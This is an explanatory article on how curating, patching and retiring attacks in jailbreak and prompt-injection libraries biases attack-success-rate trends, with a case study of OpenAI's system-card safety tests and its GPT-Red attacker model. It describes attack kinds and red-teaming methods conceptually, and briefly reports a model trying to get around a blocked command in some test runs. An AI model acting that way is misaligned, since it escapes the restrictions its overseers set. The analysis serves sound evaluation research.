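# Selection Bias in Curated Attack Libraries and the Trends They Produce

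## What an attack library is and how its contents shape a trend

An attack library is a maintained collection of attacks that developers and evaluators run against successive AI models. They usually report the percentage of attacks that succeed against each model. Companies quote these percentages when they release a model, and researchers quote them when they ask whether models in general are getting safer. But people choose which attacks to add to the library and which to remove. Those choices alone can raise or lower the percentage when the models haven't changed, so a comparison can mislead even though it appears to give every model the same test.

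Most libraries hold jailbreaks, prompt injections or both. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and meant to redirect the agent from its user's task. For both kinds of attack, a judge decides whether the attack worked. The judge can be a person, a panel or a program, often another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), for instance, defines ASR as confirmed jailbreaks divided by total attempts, and counts an attempt as confirmed only if at least four of five judges rule it harmful.

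One example is garak, a free testing tool from NVIDIA. Its "probes" send attack prompts, and its "detectors" check each response for the failure being tested. According to garak's *FAQ*, each probe collects several responses to every prompt because a language model's output often varies between runs. An attack that worked once may therefore have succeeded by chance.

### The life of one attack

A researcher who finds a new jailbreak has probably tried many prompts on whatever model she had available, and she writes up only the one that worked. So before any curator gets involved, the known attacks have already been selected for working on the models of the time.

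Next, someone has to accept the attack into a library. Anyone can propose an attack for garak by opening an issue with a description and some example prompts. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has a more formal procedure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the consortium takes attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and invents none of its own. A published attack typically comes with settings and variants. The team tries a range of these on about 15 development prompts against three models, then adds the attack to the library with the settings that had the highest ASR against those models.

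The attack then goes into use. An edition is the exact contents of a library at one time. The first full edition of the MLCommons library has twelve attacks, which the team applied to 264 harmful requests and ran against eight models whose weights are public. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% under attack, leaving out one attack that the automated judge could not handle. MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

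Developers eventually learn about most published attacks and patch them. A patch can fix the underlying weakness or just block the known route to it. In *P2Patch* (2026), an AI agent attacked repairs to ordinary software that had each been built to stop one known exploit. In 41% of runs, the repair blocked that exploit but failed against a different one for the same vulnerability. The 41% figure should not be applied to language models, but the same thing can clearly happen there. Maple and colleagues note that a developer may train a system to recognise the look of a jailbreak and reject it even when the request inside is harmless. Three of their larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than on the plain requests. Such training would produce this result, although the team also lists real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts and errors by the judge as possible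 causes.

Finally, someone retires the attack. It may have stopped working on every system, so that running it costs money and reveals nothing, or the judge may be unable to score it. The whole test may also have reached saturation, meaning that leading systems score so close to the limit that it no longer separates them. OpenAI has retired some of its own tests for this reason. At each of these steps, what happens to the attack depends partly on how well it works and against which systems, and this dependence causes the bias.

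### What a success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ask when two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared. They start with clinical trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, against 40% on the old one, those figures describe the patients in the trial. They are only evidence for the claim that the new drug is better, which is about patients who will take it later. Similarly, a 40% ASR describes how a set of attacks performed in one test, while the claim that model B is safer than model A is about some larger quantity that the test estimates.

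The ASR estimates the probability that an attack succeeds against a given system. In their account, a threat model defines that probability by fixing three things: a success criterion, meaning what kind of response counts as harmful; a distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests the attacker makes and how often; and the conditions, such as the attacker's resources, information and method.

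Comparing two ASRs is meaningful only if the quantities they are meant to measure are themselves comparable, a condition Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Each ASR must also be a valid measurement of its quantity.

Conceptual coherence is easy to lose. Huang and colleagues had reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, against 31% for an established rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% came from collecting 392 responses per request and selecting the most promising, while the rival got a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on one try has a probability of 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak. The published single-try success rate for those requests was 31%. With 50 tries each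 and more random output, at least one try succeeded for 83% of them. An evaluator who reports single tries one year and the best of 50 the next could therefore show an alarming rise in attack success even if nothing else had changed.

Validity often fails at the judge. Let α be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then for single tries

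expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have α = 0.5 and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other, which could happen if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. A judge that is equally accurate on two models can therefore still distort the comparison if it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Real judges disagree by more than this. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which unchanged requests, asked repeatedly, "succeeded" 100% of the time according to a check that looked only for refusal phrases, 50% according to a language model that graded the content of the answers, and 42% according to an informal manual review.

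Chouldechova and colleagues argue that repeating a procedure, with the same attacks, number of tries and judge, is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If the new model's training data included the test, the test no longer measures what it did before. A tester in Canada may need different prompts in English and French to measure the same thing.

The most important gap for a library is between the attacks it holds and the target population, the weighted set of attacks whose success rate we want to estimate. The target might be every publicly known jailbreak, each counted once, or the attacks users send, weighted by frequency. An evaluator worried about a determined adversary would put nearly all the weight on the few attacks that work best. Selection bias arises when an attack's chance of being in the library is related to its success against the systems being compared.

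### The bias formula

Its size follows from a short piece of algebra. Give every attack in the target population a success probability p against some model. Let S = 1 if the attack is in the library and S = 0 if it is not. The true ASR is the population average E[p]. The library's ASR estimates E[p | S = 1], the average among the attacks it contains. Then

E[p | S = 1] − E[p] = Cov(p, S) / P(S).

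Here P(S) is the share of the population that the library contains. Cov(p, S) is positive when attacks in the library tend to work better than those outside it, and negative when they tend to work worse. The formula follows from writing the covariance as E[pS] − E[p]P(S), replacing E[pS] with E[p | S = 1] × P(S), which is equal to it, and dividing by P(S).

Survey statisticians know this result well. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives it for any dataset that covers part of a population, and stresses that it is an exact identity requiring no assumptions about how the data were collected. He also concludes that a dataset's size doesn't remove selection bias, which should worry anyone who trusts a library because it holds thousands of attacks. In a survey around the 2016 US election, he estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between supporting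 Donald Trump and responding to the survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a proper random sample of 400.

Low coverage, on the other hand, is harmless if it is unrelated to the quantity being measured. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, ran two Swedish surveys for which they already knew people's incomes. In a university department, only 28% replied, yet average pay was almost identical among those who replied and those who did not. In the town of Solna, 41% replied, and their average income was about 383,000 kronor, compared with 352,000 for everyone in the sample. Solna had the higher response rate but the larger error, because richer people there were more likely to reply.

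For a trend from model A to model B on the same library, subtract one bias from the other:

false part of the trend = Cov(p_B − p_A, S) / P(S).

A trend is easier to get right than a single score, because a library distorts the trend only when the success rates of its attacks changed, on average, by more or less than those of the attacks left out. A library can therefore consist entirely of unusually strong attacks and still give the right trend.

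An attack library's bias can change even when its contents do not. *Big data, big problems* (2021) demonstrates this with a vaccination survey in which one group is always less likely to respond and also less inclined to get vaccinated. Before anyone is vaccinated, the survey is exactly right because everyone truthfully answers no. An error appears as vaccination spreads, even though nobody's chance of responding has changed. Similarly, a library of known attacks could match the target population perfectly when it is built, then become less representative as developers patch the attacks they know.

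If the library changes between A and B, the two scores have different values of S and the subtraction no longer applies. The evaluator then has to work out each bias separately or link the two editions of the library, for example by running one model on both.

### Selecting on an old model's failures

Curators prefer attacks that have been shown to work, usually by succeeding against an existing model. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks. Against each of two models, A and B, 100 of the attacks are strong and succeed 55% of the time, while the other 900 are weak and succeed 5% of the time. The true ASR is 10% for each model, because the expected successes are 55 from the strong attacks and 45 from the weak ones, out of 1,000.

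The curator runs every attack once on A and keeps those that succeed, which on average leaves 100 attacks, 55 strong and 45 weak. A's recorded score on this library is 100% by construction. B's expected score is 0.55 × 55 + 0.05 × 45 = 32.5 successes, or 32.5%. Although B, the newer model, is no safer than A, it seems to have blocked about two thirds of the attacks that defeated A.

This is regression to the mean. When the most extreme results of a noisy measurement are selected and measured again, the new results are on average less extreme. The 45 weak attacks are in the library because they succeeded on A by luck, and there is no reason to expect the same luck on B. B's 32.5% is still well above the true 10%, because the selection also picked up a disproportionate share of strong attacks. The library therefore overstates A's score by 90 percentage points and B's by 22.5.

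(The trend formula still holds here, but one has to put in A's recorded result for each attack, 1 or 0, in place of its probability. In terms of probabilities A and B are identical and the formula correctly gives a false trend of zero. The entire error comes from reusing the very runs that did the selecting.)

In this case, the problem is easy to fix by running A again. A also scores about 32.5% on fresh attempts, and the gap disappears. Any evaluator who builds a library from one model's failures should rerun that model before publishing a comparison.

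Rerunning the attacks on A won't be enough if each attack either always works or never works on a given model. Suppose 55 of the 100 strong attacks and 45 of the 900 weak ones always work on A, and the rest never do. The same proportions hold for B, but within each group, which attacks work on B is unrelated to which work on A. The true ASRs are still 10% each. The curator again keeps the 100 attacks that work on A, and B again scores 32.5%. But A now scores 100% on every rerun, because the attacks fit its particular weaknesses. To find this out, the evaluator needs attacks selected without using A.

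The best measurements of how much of the gap is luck and how much is fit come from ordinary benchmarks, where some designers drop the questions that most of a panel of models can answer. A wrong answer on these benchmarks corresponds to a successful attack in a library. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that a model's own vote on such a panel can never raise its score on the remaining questions, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring. The model's vote matters only when the rest of the panel is at the threshold, and in those cases the designers keep the questions it fails and drop the ones it passes.

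Li measured a penalty of 4.07 points on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and 6.48 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using panels of eight models. The penalty was smaller with larger panels, falling to 0.39 points on BigCodeBench with 96 models and 1.03 on MMLU with 64. Li then scored the BigCodeBench models on answers that were not used in the vote, from a differently worded version of the same tasks, and about a third of the penalty remained. This suggests that most of the effect in that setting came from the particular answers, and a smaller but real part from lasting properties of the model. The result is only a rough guide to attacks. The two versions share their tasks, so the second is not an independent rerun, and a jailbreak optimised against one model may fit that model far more closely than a hard programming task does.

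The disadvantage can also extend to related models. Li found that when half of an eight-model panel came from one model line, non-voting models from that line lost 0.66 points relative to comparable models from other lines. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang et al., 2021) had warned that filtering questions against one model can make a test unfairly hard for other models built on the same base. A developer's successive models are often closely related, so a library built from one company's failures may make its later models look worse than a competitor's, even while making them look better than their own predecessor.

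MLCommons bars from the test any model that helped to create or tune the attacks, but it missed one case. One attack used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate its prompts, and a version of the same model was among the eight systems tested. The model was also one of the three on which the team had compared settings. Maple and colleagues found the overlap after the runs, kept the results and say that the model's measured loss of safety may be too high. Removing the attack would not have changed the model's grade.

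Selecting on failures causes another problem that no rerun will reveal. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that a test built from one model's errors loses coverage of what that model already does well. In the example above, the curator discarded the 900 attacks that A had resisted. If B's developers had accidentally broken the defence that stopped those attacks, all 900 could succeed against B without changing its score on the library.

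### A library that stands still

The opposite habit is to never change the contents. A library might hold 100 attacks that succeed 50% of the time against this year's model. The developer patches them, and they succeed 5% of the time against next year's model. Meanwhile, attackers have come up with 50 new attacks that succeed 50% of the time against it.

ASR on the frozen library falls from 50% to 5%. Over all 150 current attacks, weighted equally, it is (100 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.50) / 150 = 20%. An attacker who knows about the new attacks uses only those and gets 50%, the same as before. All three numbers are correct, but they apply to different target populations, and the 5% is wrong only if someone reports it as the ASR for one of the other two.

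Suppose the new attacks would also have succeeded half the time on the older model, had anyone known of them. Then the true success rate across all 150 attacks fell from 50% to 20%, or 30 points, while the frozen library showed a fall of 45. The trend formula gives the same 15-point difference. The success rate fell by 45 points for attacks inside the library and did not change for those outside it, because the developer knew about the first group. Unlike in the earlier example, rerunning the old model on the library would not correct this error, because it would produce the same figures.

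*JailMeter* (2026) reports such a trend for eleven published jailbreak methods run against four Llama models and eight GPT models. ASR generally falls for the newer models, which the paper attributes to better safety training. That may well be right, but developers of newer models have also had longer to study the older attacks, and either explanation would produce a decline in ASR for published methods. Maple and colleagues' findings are similarly ambiguous. They could not always reproduce the success rates reported in the attacks' original publications, and they suggest that newer models may resist attacks that are now several years old. They also point to differing definitions of success and to attacks that do not transfer well between models.

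Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, think that security benchmarks should work like a consumer price index, with a basket that is updated to stay representative. They note that intrusion-detection datasets from the 1990s were used for over a decade, though they were obsolete within two years of release. Their paper is about tests of how well AI agents *find* vulnerabilities. Old material can raise scores on these tests, because the agent may have read the published solutions, whereas in an attack library it has the opposite effect on the headline figure. In both cases, the basket is out of date. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) likewise criticizes stale attack suites for missing newer mechanisms.

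When the basket behind a price index changes, a change in the index mixes changed prices with changed contents. Updating an attack library while the model also changes causes the same confusion. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison over time, alongside a live set that keeps up with new threats. A frozen library can still show whether the developer fixed those particular attacks and whether the fixes lasted.

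### Adding and retiring attacks

Few curators leave a library unchanged. Adding an attack raises a model's ASR if the attack succeeds more often than the library's current average, and lowers it if the attack succeeds less often. Retiring an attack has the opposite effect. The table starts from the 150 attacks above, 100 of them patched and 50 new, with an ASR of 20%. The model is the same in every row.

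| Change to the library | Attacks afterwards | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 20% |
| Retire all 100 patched attacks | 50 | 50% |
| Retire 50 of the patched attacks | 100 | 27.5% |
| Retire 25 of the new attacks | 125 | 14% |
| Retire all 50 new attacks | 100 | 5% |
| Add 50 more attacks that succeed 50% of the time | 200 | 27.5% |
| Add 50 more attacks that succeed 5% of the time | 200 | 16.25% |

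Retiring attacks can bias the trend in either direction, depending on how they were performing on the model under test. Dropping attacks that no longer work makes the model look worse, and curators naturally do this because dead attacks are dull and cost money to run. Dropping attacks that still work makes the model look better, and this can also happen for innocent reasons, such as the automated judge being unable to score them. A changelog that lists only the names or number of retired attacks is therefore not enough to determine the direction of the bias.

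Three curators who test the same two models and know of the same attacks can publish different trends, depending on how they maintain their libraries. The first freezes the library and publishes a fall in ASR from 50% to 5%. The second keeps every old attack, adds the new ones, and publishes a fall from 50% to 20%. The third adds the new attacks but retires the patched ones, and publishes 50% both times. If the third curator keeps replacing patched attacks with ones just shown to work in each edition, the ASR can stay near 50% for years, even if the models improve greatly and each new batch of attacks takes ten times as much effort to find as the one before, because ASR doesn't measure that effort.

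A reader can tell these cases apart only with results for each attack. The garak report for each run includes every prompt, response and score, so anyone with the file can drop or restore an attack and recompute the rate. MLCommons keeps similar records for its secret attacks and lets authorised auditors and researchers see them, while everyone else sees only the totals.

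## OpenAI's system cards: tests retired when saturated and rebuilt from earlier failures

OpenAI also publishes totals rather than individual attack results, but it publishes them often and usually explains why it has changed a test. It releases a system card, a report on capabilities and safety, with each major model. Between August 2025 and September 2026, it replaced most of its tests of how models handle harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections.

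| Date | Model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI calls its Standard set of harmful requests saturated and turns to a harder set, the Production Benchmarks |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | A multi-turn jailbreak test replaces one based on StrongREJECT; first estimates from ordinary traffic |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI merges two categories of the Production Benchmarks and reports a harder injection test, Search and Function-Calling |
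| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 (update) | OpenAI adds injection tests that use its own attacker model, GPT-Red |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI drops the Connectors and Search and Function-Calling tests and adds a fixed set of jailbreaks |

As of November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed several addenda to the GPT-6 cards but no card for GPT-6.2.

Most scores in these cards are the percentage of responses that the judge rated safe, so a higher score is better. The ASR is 100% minus the score.

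### Two sets of harmful requests

In August 2025, OpenAI was using two sets of requests for content that its policies forbid, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. These are mostly plain requests rather than jailbreaks, but OpenAI chooses and retires them much as the curator of an attack library chooses and retires attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), recent models were close to perfect on the older set, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, so it was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. OpenAI planned to stop publishing it and rely on the newer set, the Production Benchmarks, whose conversations have several rounds of prompts and responses.

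Results from the same month suggest this was a good reason. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares two new models with an older one, o4-mini, on both sets. The new models were generally within one or two points of o4-mini on the Standard set but tended to do significantly better on the Production Benchmarks, so the Standard set alone would not have shown the difference.

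OpenAI has since changed its description of the Production Benchmarks. In the GPT-5 card, it called the conversations "representative of production data", meaning real use of its products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) instead describes them as representative of "challenging examples" from that data, and explains that OpenAI built the set around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The card also warns that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic. A 20% failure rate would be alarming under the first description, because it would apply to ordinary users, but under the second it would mean only that the model fails a fifth of a set of cases chosen for their difficulty.

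### Why scores on old failures need not rise

Scores on the Production Benchmarks don't go up with every release, even though a test built from one model's failures makes the next model look better than it is. The table below includes GPT-5.5 twice because its scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) differ from those in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026).

| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.5 (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
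|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Harassment | 0.790 | 0.822 | merged with hate | merged with hate |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.945 |
| Gore ("violence" until July) | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.708 |
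| Sexual | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.966 | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.973 |

In the April figures, GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 in three categories, including harassment (0.822 versus 0.790), and lower in the other six. OpenAI judged the two models on par and noted that most of the declines were not statistically significant.

This is less surprising than it looks, because choosing tests that earlier models failed produces an artificial rise in scores only once, between the models that supplied the failures and the first model that did not. OpenAI was already using the Production Benchmarks in August 2025, long before it released GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Unless it has since added GPT-5.4's failures to the set, the selection lowers neither model's score, and comparing them is about as fair as on any other fixed test.

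OpenAI traced the decline in the hate score, from 0.943 to 0.868, to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, but the judge had marked them as unsafe. GPT-5.5 presumably lost more points than GPT-5.4 on the same test because it was more willing to provide this permitted help.

### Comparing scores across cards

In July, OpenAI merged hate and harassment into one category. GPT-5.5's score for hate rose from 0.868 to 1.000, even though the category now included harassment, where it had scored 0.822. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 stayed the same to three decimal places in every category, including hate. OpenAI says its figures for older models come from recent versions of those models, but it seems to have rerun only GPT-5.5 and copied the rest from April. If so, the hate row shows GPT-5.4's score on the old test next to scores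 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the new one.

The trend from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol can reverse depending on which of GPT-5.5's two scores a reader uses. On self-harm, Sol's 0.945 is worse than GPT-5.5's April score of 0.959 but better than its July score of 0.917. On violent illicit behaviour, Sol is 4.5 points worse than GPT-5.5's April score and 0.6 points worse than its July score.

OpenAI advises readers not to compare scores from earlier cards directly with the current table, because its policies, judges and datasets change over time. The safest comparison is between models that OpenAI ran together for the same card, which for the July card are probably only GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models.

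The older model may also have changed between cards. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on what developers disclose after releasing a model, points out that the GPT-5 card identifies models by family names such as gpt-5-thinking, whereas outside developers use dated snapshots. An auditor therefore cannot tell which snapshot produced a given score. Two editions of a test can be linked by running the same model, called a bridge model, on both. If OpenAI updated that model between the two runs, part of the difference between its scores comes from the update.

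OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports scores for the same models on two versions of some tests. These tests measure whether an agent respects restrictions and are not attack libraries. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on a slightly updated one. A reader comparing Sol's score on the original version with a newer model's score on the updated one could have mistaken the difference between versions for a change in behaviour.

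### Estimates from ordinary conversations

The Production Benchmarks can't show how often ChatGPT gives users harmful content, so OpenAI began estimating this separately, starting with GPT-5.4. It took users' past conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 write a new final response to each. An automated judge then labelled the responses. From these labels, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, leaving about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs.

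In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI used conversations with GPT-5.4 to estimate that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would violate the harassment policy. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the harassment cases in the same card's Production Benchmarks, a rate about 300 times as high. Both figures can be right, because the estimate covers users' requests in general, while the benchmarks use conversations that OpenAI picked because earlier models had handled them badly.

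The traffic estimates have their own biases, several of which OpenAI acknowledges. User requests change over time, as do OpenAI's methods for processing and judging conversations, and the original model's full context is hard to recreate. To check for these errors, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 write new responses to its own past conversations, which should contain violations at the same rate as the originals. The rates differed enough that OpenAI reported "sometimes significant biases". The typical error was smaller by July, when OpenAI found that its simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 differed by a median factor of 1.2, with larger errors mostly in rare categories. The July sample excluded conversations with images or other media and any from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

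These estimates also become incomparable when the method changes. The three cards estimated 47, 56 and, for GPT-5.6 Sol, 8.6 harassment violations in 100,000. Most of the apparent fall of more than 80% in the last generation probably comes from OpenAI's new pipeline. When OpenAI ran both GPT-5.5 and Sol through that pipeline, it found only two significant differences. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI had changed the pipeline so much that it could not fairly check its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release.

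For someone worried about jailbreaks, the bigger limitation is that few users are attackers. Even when the sample includes an attacker, he was responding to the old model in every turn before the last, so he can't try something else when the new model refuses. The method is better suited to OpenAI's original purpose of checking for large increases in harmful behaviour during normal use.

Tests built from earlier failures can also show a decline that measurements of real use do not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August supplement to the July card, covers a new version of Sol for ChatGPT. In simulated conversations about self-harm, again built around earlier failures, the new version scored 0.901, against 0.967 for the model it was replacing. The decline was statistically significant, yet OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in online experiments with the new version. The test may have exaggerated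 a problem that few users encounter, or the experiments may have been too small to detect a rare one. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

### Prompt injections and GPT-Red

OpenAI's main injection tests covered connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email, and function calling, in which a model uses outside software. In the cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI acknowledged that both tests came from the same data it had used for training, so they did not measure how well a model would resist new attacks. This is an extreme case of developers patching known attacks, because OpenAI had trained its models on other attacks from the same collection.

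Scores rose quickly. OpenAI's July figures include a newer test, Search and Function-Calling, which uses stronger attacks in much the same format.

| Model | Connectors | Search and Function-Calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

In September, OpenAI retired both tests, saying that recent models had saturated them. Connectors was clearly saturated. But two months earlier, 9% of attacks in Search and Function-Calling had still succeeded against OpenAI's flagship model, and more than 10% had succeeded against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Astra may well have scored close to 100% on that test, but OpenAI did not publish its score, so nobody outside the company can check whether the test had stopped being useful. Publishing the score would also have let readers compare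 Astra with older models.

By then OpenAI had replaced these tests with attacks from GPT-Red, a language model it trains to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the training as self-play. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the models it attacks earn one when they resist and still finish their original task. As those models improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. In a copy of an earlier injection competition, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

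OpenAI added GPT-Red results to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3. Some of these attacks were hidden in material that an agent reads. In others, which OpenAI calls direct injections, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives Sol's attack success rate as about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for hidden ones. A month later, Astra's defence rate against hidden attacks was 99.79%, up from 96.23% for Sol. Sol's 96.23% matches the 3.77% attack success rate from August, which suggests that at least these two cards describe the same test. On a related test of direct attacks, Astra resisted 99.99%, and OpenAI also called that test saturated.

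A test against such a strong attacker can still share the problems of an old library. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.3. It measured the results in environments kept out of training, so the models were not just recalling particular scenarios. But they had practised against the attacker that was now testing them, and they may score worse against one that attacks differently.

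### Astra's fixed set of jailbreaks

OpenAI's older jailbreak test, based on a public benchmark called StrongREJECT, combined known jailbreaks with requests from OpenAI's own tests of disallowed content. By August 2025, OpenAI's models were scoring close to the maximum. OpenAI reported scores between 0.995 and 0.999 for GPT-5's thinking model, depending on the category, and between 0.985 and 0.995 for its predecessor, o3. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced the test with a harder one in which the attacker holds a conversation with the model.

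Six months later, OpenAI added a new static test alongside it, made up of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote the prompts under instructions to jailbreak past GPT models. OpenAI reported these refusal rates:

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
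| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about one to five points on either side, so chance cannot explain the differences between Astra and the two older models. But the intervals account only for random variation within a set of prompts, not for how the set was chosen. OpenAI calls the low scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "expected" because it had designed the prompts to beat earlier models, and adds that the scores do not represent performance on real traffic.

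The table's 91.5-point gap between Astra and Sol on high-risk biology therefore doesn't measure how much safer Astra is. The attackers looked for weaknesses in older models. Astra presumably has weaknesses too, but nobody designed these prompts to find them. On another test in the same card, which uses biology requests without GPT-Red's jailbreaks, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe requests and Astra to 99.8%. Astra's lead is 5.5 points on that test and about 88 on the one with the jailbreaks.

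The gaps also cannot be compared between categories. Astra's lead over Sol is 91.5 points on high-risk biology and 32.5 on cyber, mainly because the attackers had far less success against Sol on cyber. Sol may have been more robust there, or the attackers may have practised on other models. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between the two older models, Sol and GPT-5.5. Sol did worse on high-risk biology and better on severe violence, and both differences are larger than chance would easily explain. They could have arisen solely because the attackers targeted one of these models more than the other, and OpenAI does not specify in its description of the test which past models they targeted.

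Astra refused nearly all of the biology and violence prompts in the table, most of which still worked on Sol, a model OpenAI had released only two months before Astra. This result is more informative than a high score on the older static tests, which could mean that a developer had long since patched every jailbreak in the set. The comparison within the GPT-6 family is also fairer than the one across generations, because the attackers had targeted earlier models in all three cases. Astra's lead of 23.5 points over GPT-6 Luna on high-risk biology therefore can't come from Luna having been the target.

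OpenAI could measure how much of Astra's lead over Sol comes from the choice of target by having the same attackers write a second set of prompts against Astra, with the same amount of computing power, and running both sets on both models. If Sol refused most of the prompts that beat Astra, the two models would mainly have different weaknesses. The improvement would be real if those prompts also worked on Sol and the attackers had found far fewer of them than they found against Sol.

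In a public post about Astra's safety, OpenAI credits new training techniques for Astra's greater robustness, then immediately cites the cyber result, 91.5% against 59%. The sentence with the figures does not mention that the prompts were written to defeat earlier models, so a reader of it would take the whole 32.5-point gap for improvement. OpenAI did not pick the most flattering number, though, since cyber has the smallest gap of the five categories.

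### What the held-out attacker controls for

Another reason to doubt the static test is that OpenAI trains its models on attacks from GPT-Red and similar systems. Astra might therefore have learned to recognise the style of those attacks without becoming more robust to others. To test this, OpenAI generated half the prompts in each category with an attacker whose prompts it had not used in training.

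The table combines the two halves, but we can still calculate limits on each model's refusal rate for the held-out half. On high-risk biology, Astra's rate there was at least 2 × 97.3 − 100 = 94.6%, the result if it refused every prompt from the familiar attackers. Sol's was at most 2 × 5.8 = 11.6%, the result if it refused none of the familiar attackers' prompts. So even in the worst case, Astra was far ahead of Sol on prompts from an attacker it had not trained against. The same holds for severe biology (at least 96.4% against at most 20.6%) and moderate violence (at least 89.4% against at most 43.2%).

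The cyber totals don't show which model refused more of the held-out prompts. Astra refused at least 83% of them, but Sol could have refused all of them and still scored 59% overall. On severe violence, Astra refused at least 96.6% of the held-out prompts and Sol at most 96.6%. It's unlikely that scores on the two halves differed as much as these limits require, and OpenAI could easily rule it out by publishing the scores separately.

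The held-out attacker addresses the advantage that Astra may have gained from its training. It does not remove the bias against older models, because it too targeted past GPT models, which put GPT-5.5 and Sol at a disadvantage. The check is also weaker the more the held-out attacker resembles the attackers used in training, because Astra's training would have prepared it for similar attacks.

### Attackers that respond to each model

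The multi-turn test that replaced StrongREJECT avoids much of this problem. Its attackers use strategies from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The attackers change their approach during the conversation based on the model's answers, so Sol and Astra each face attacks adapted to them.

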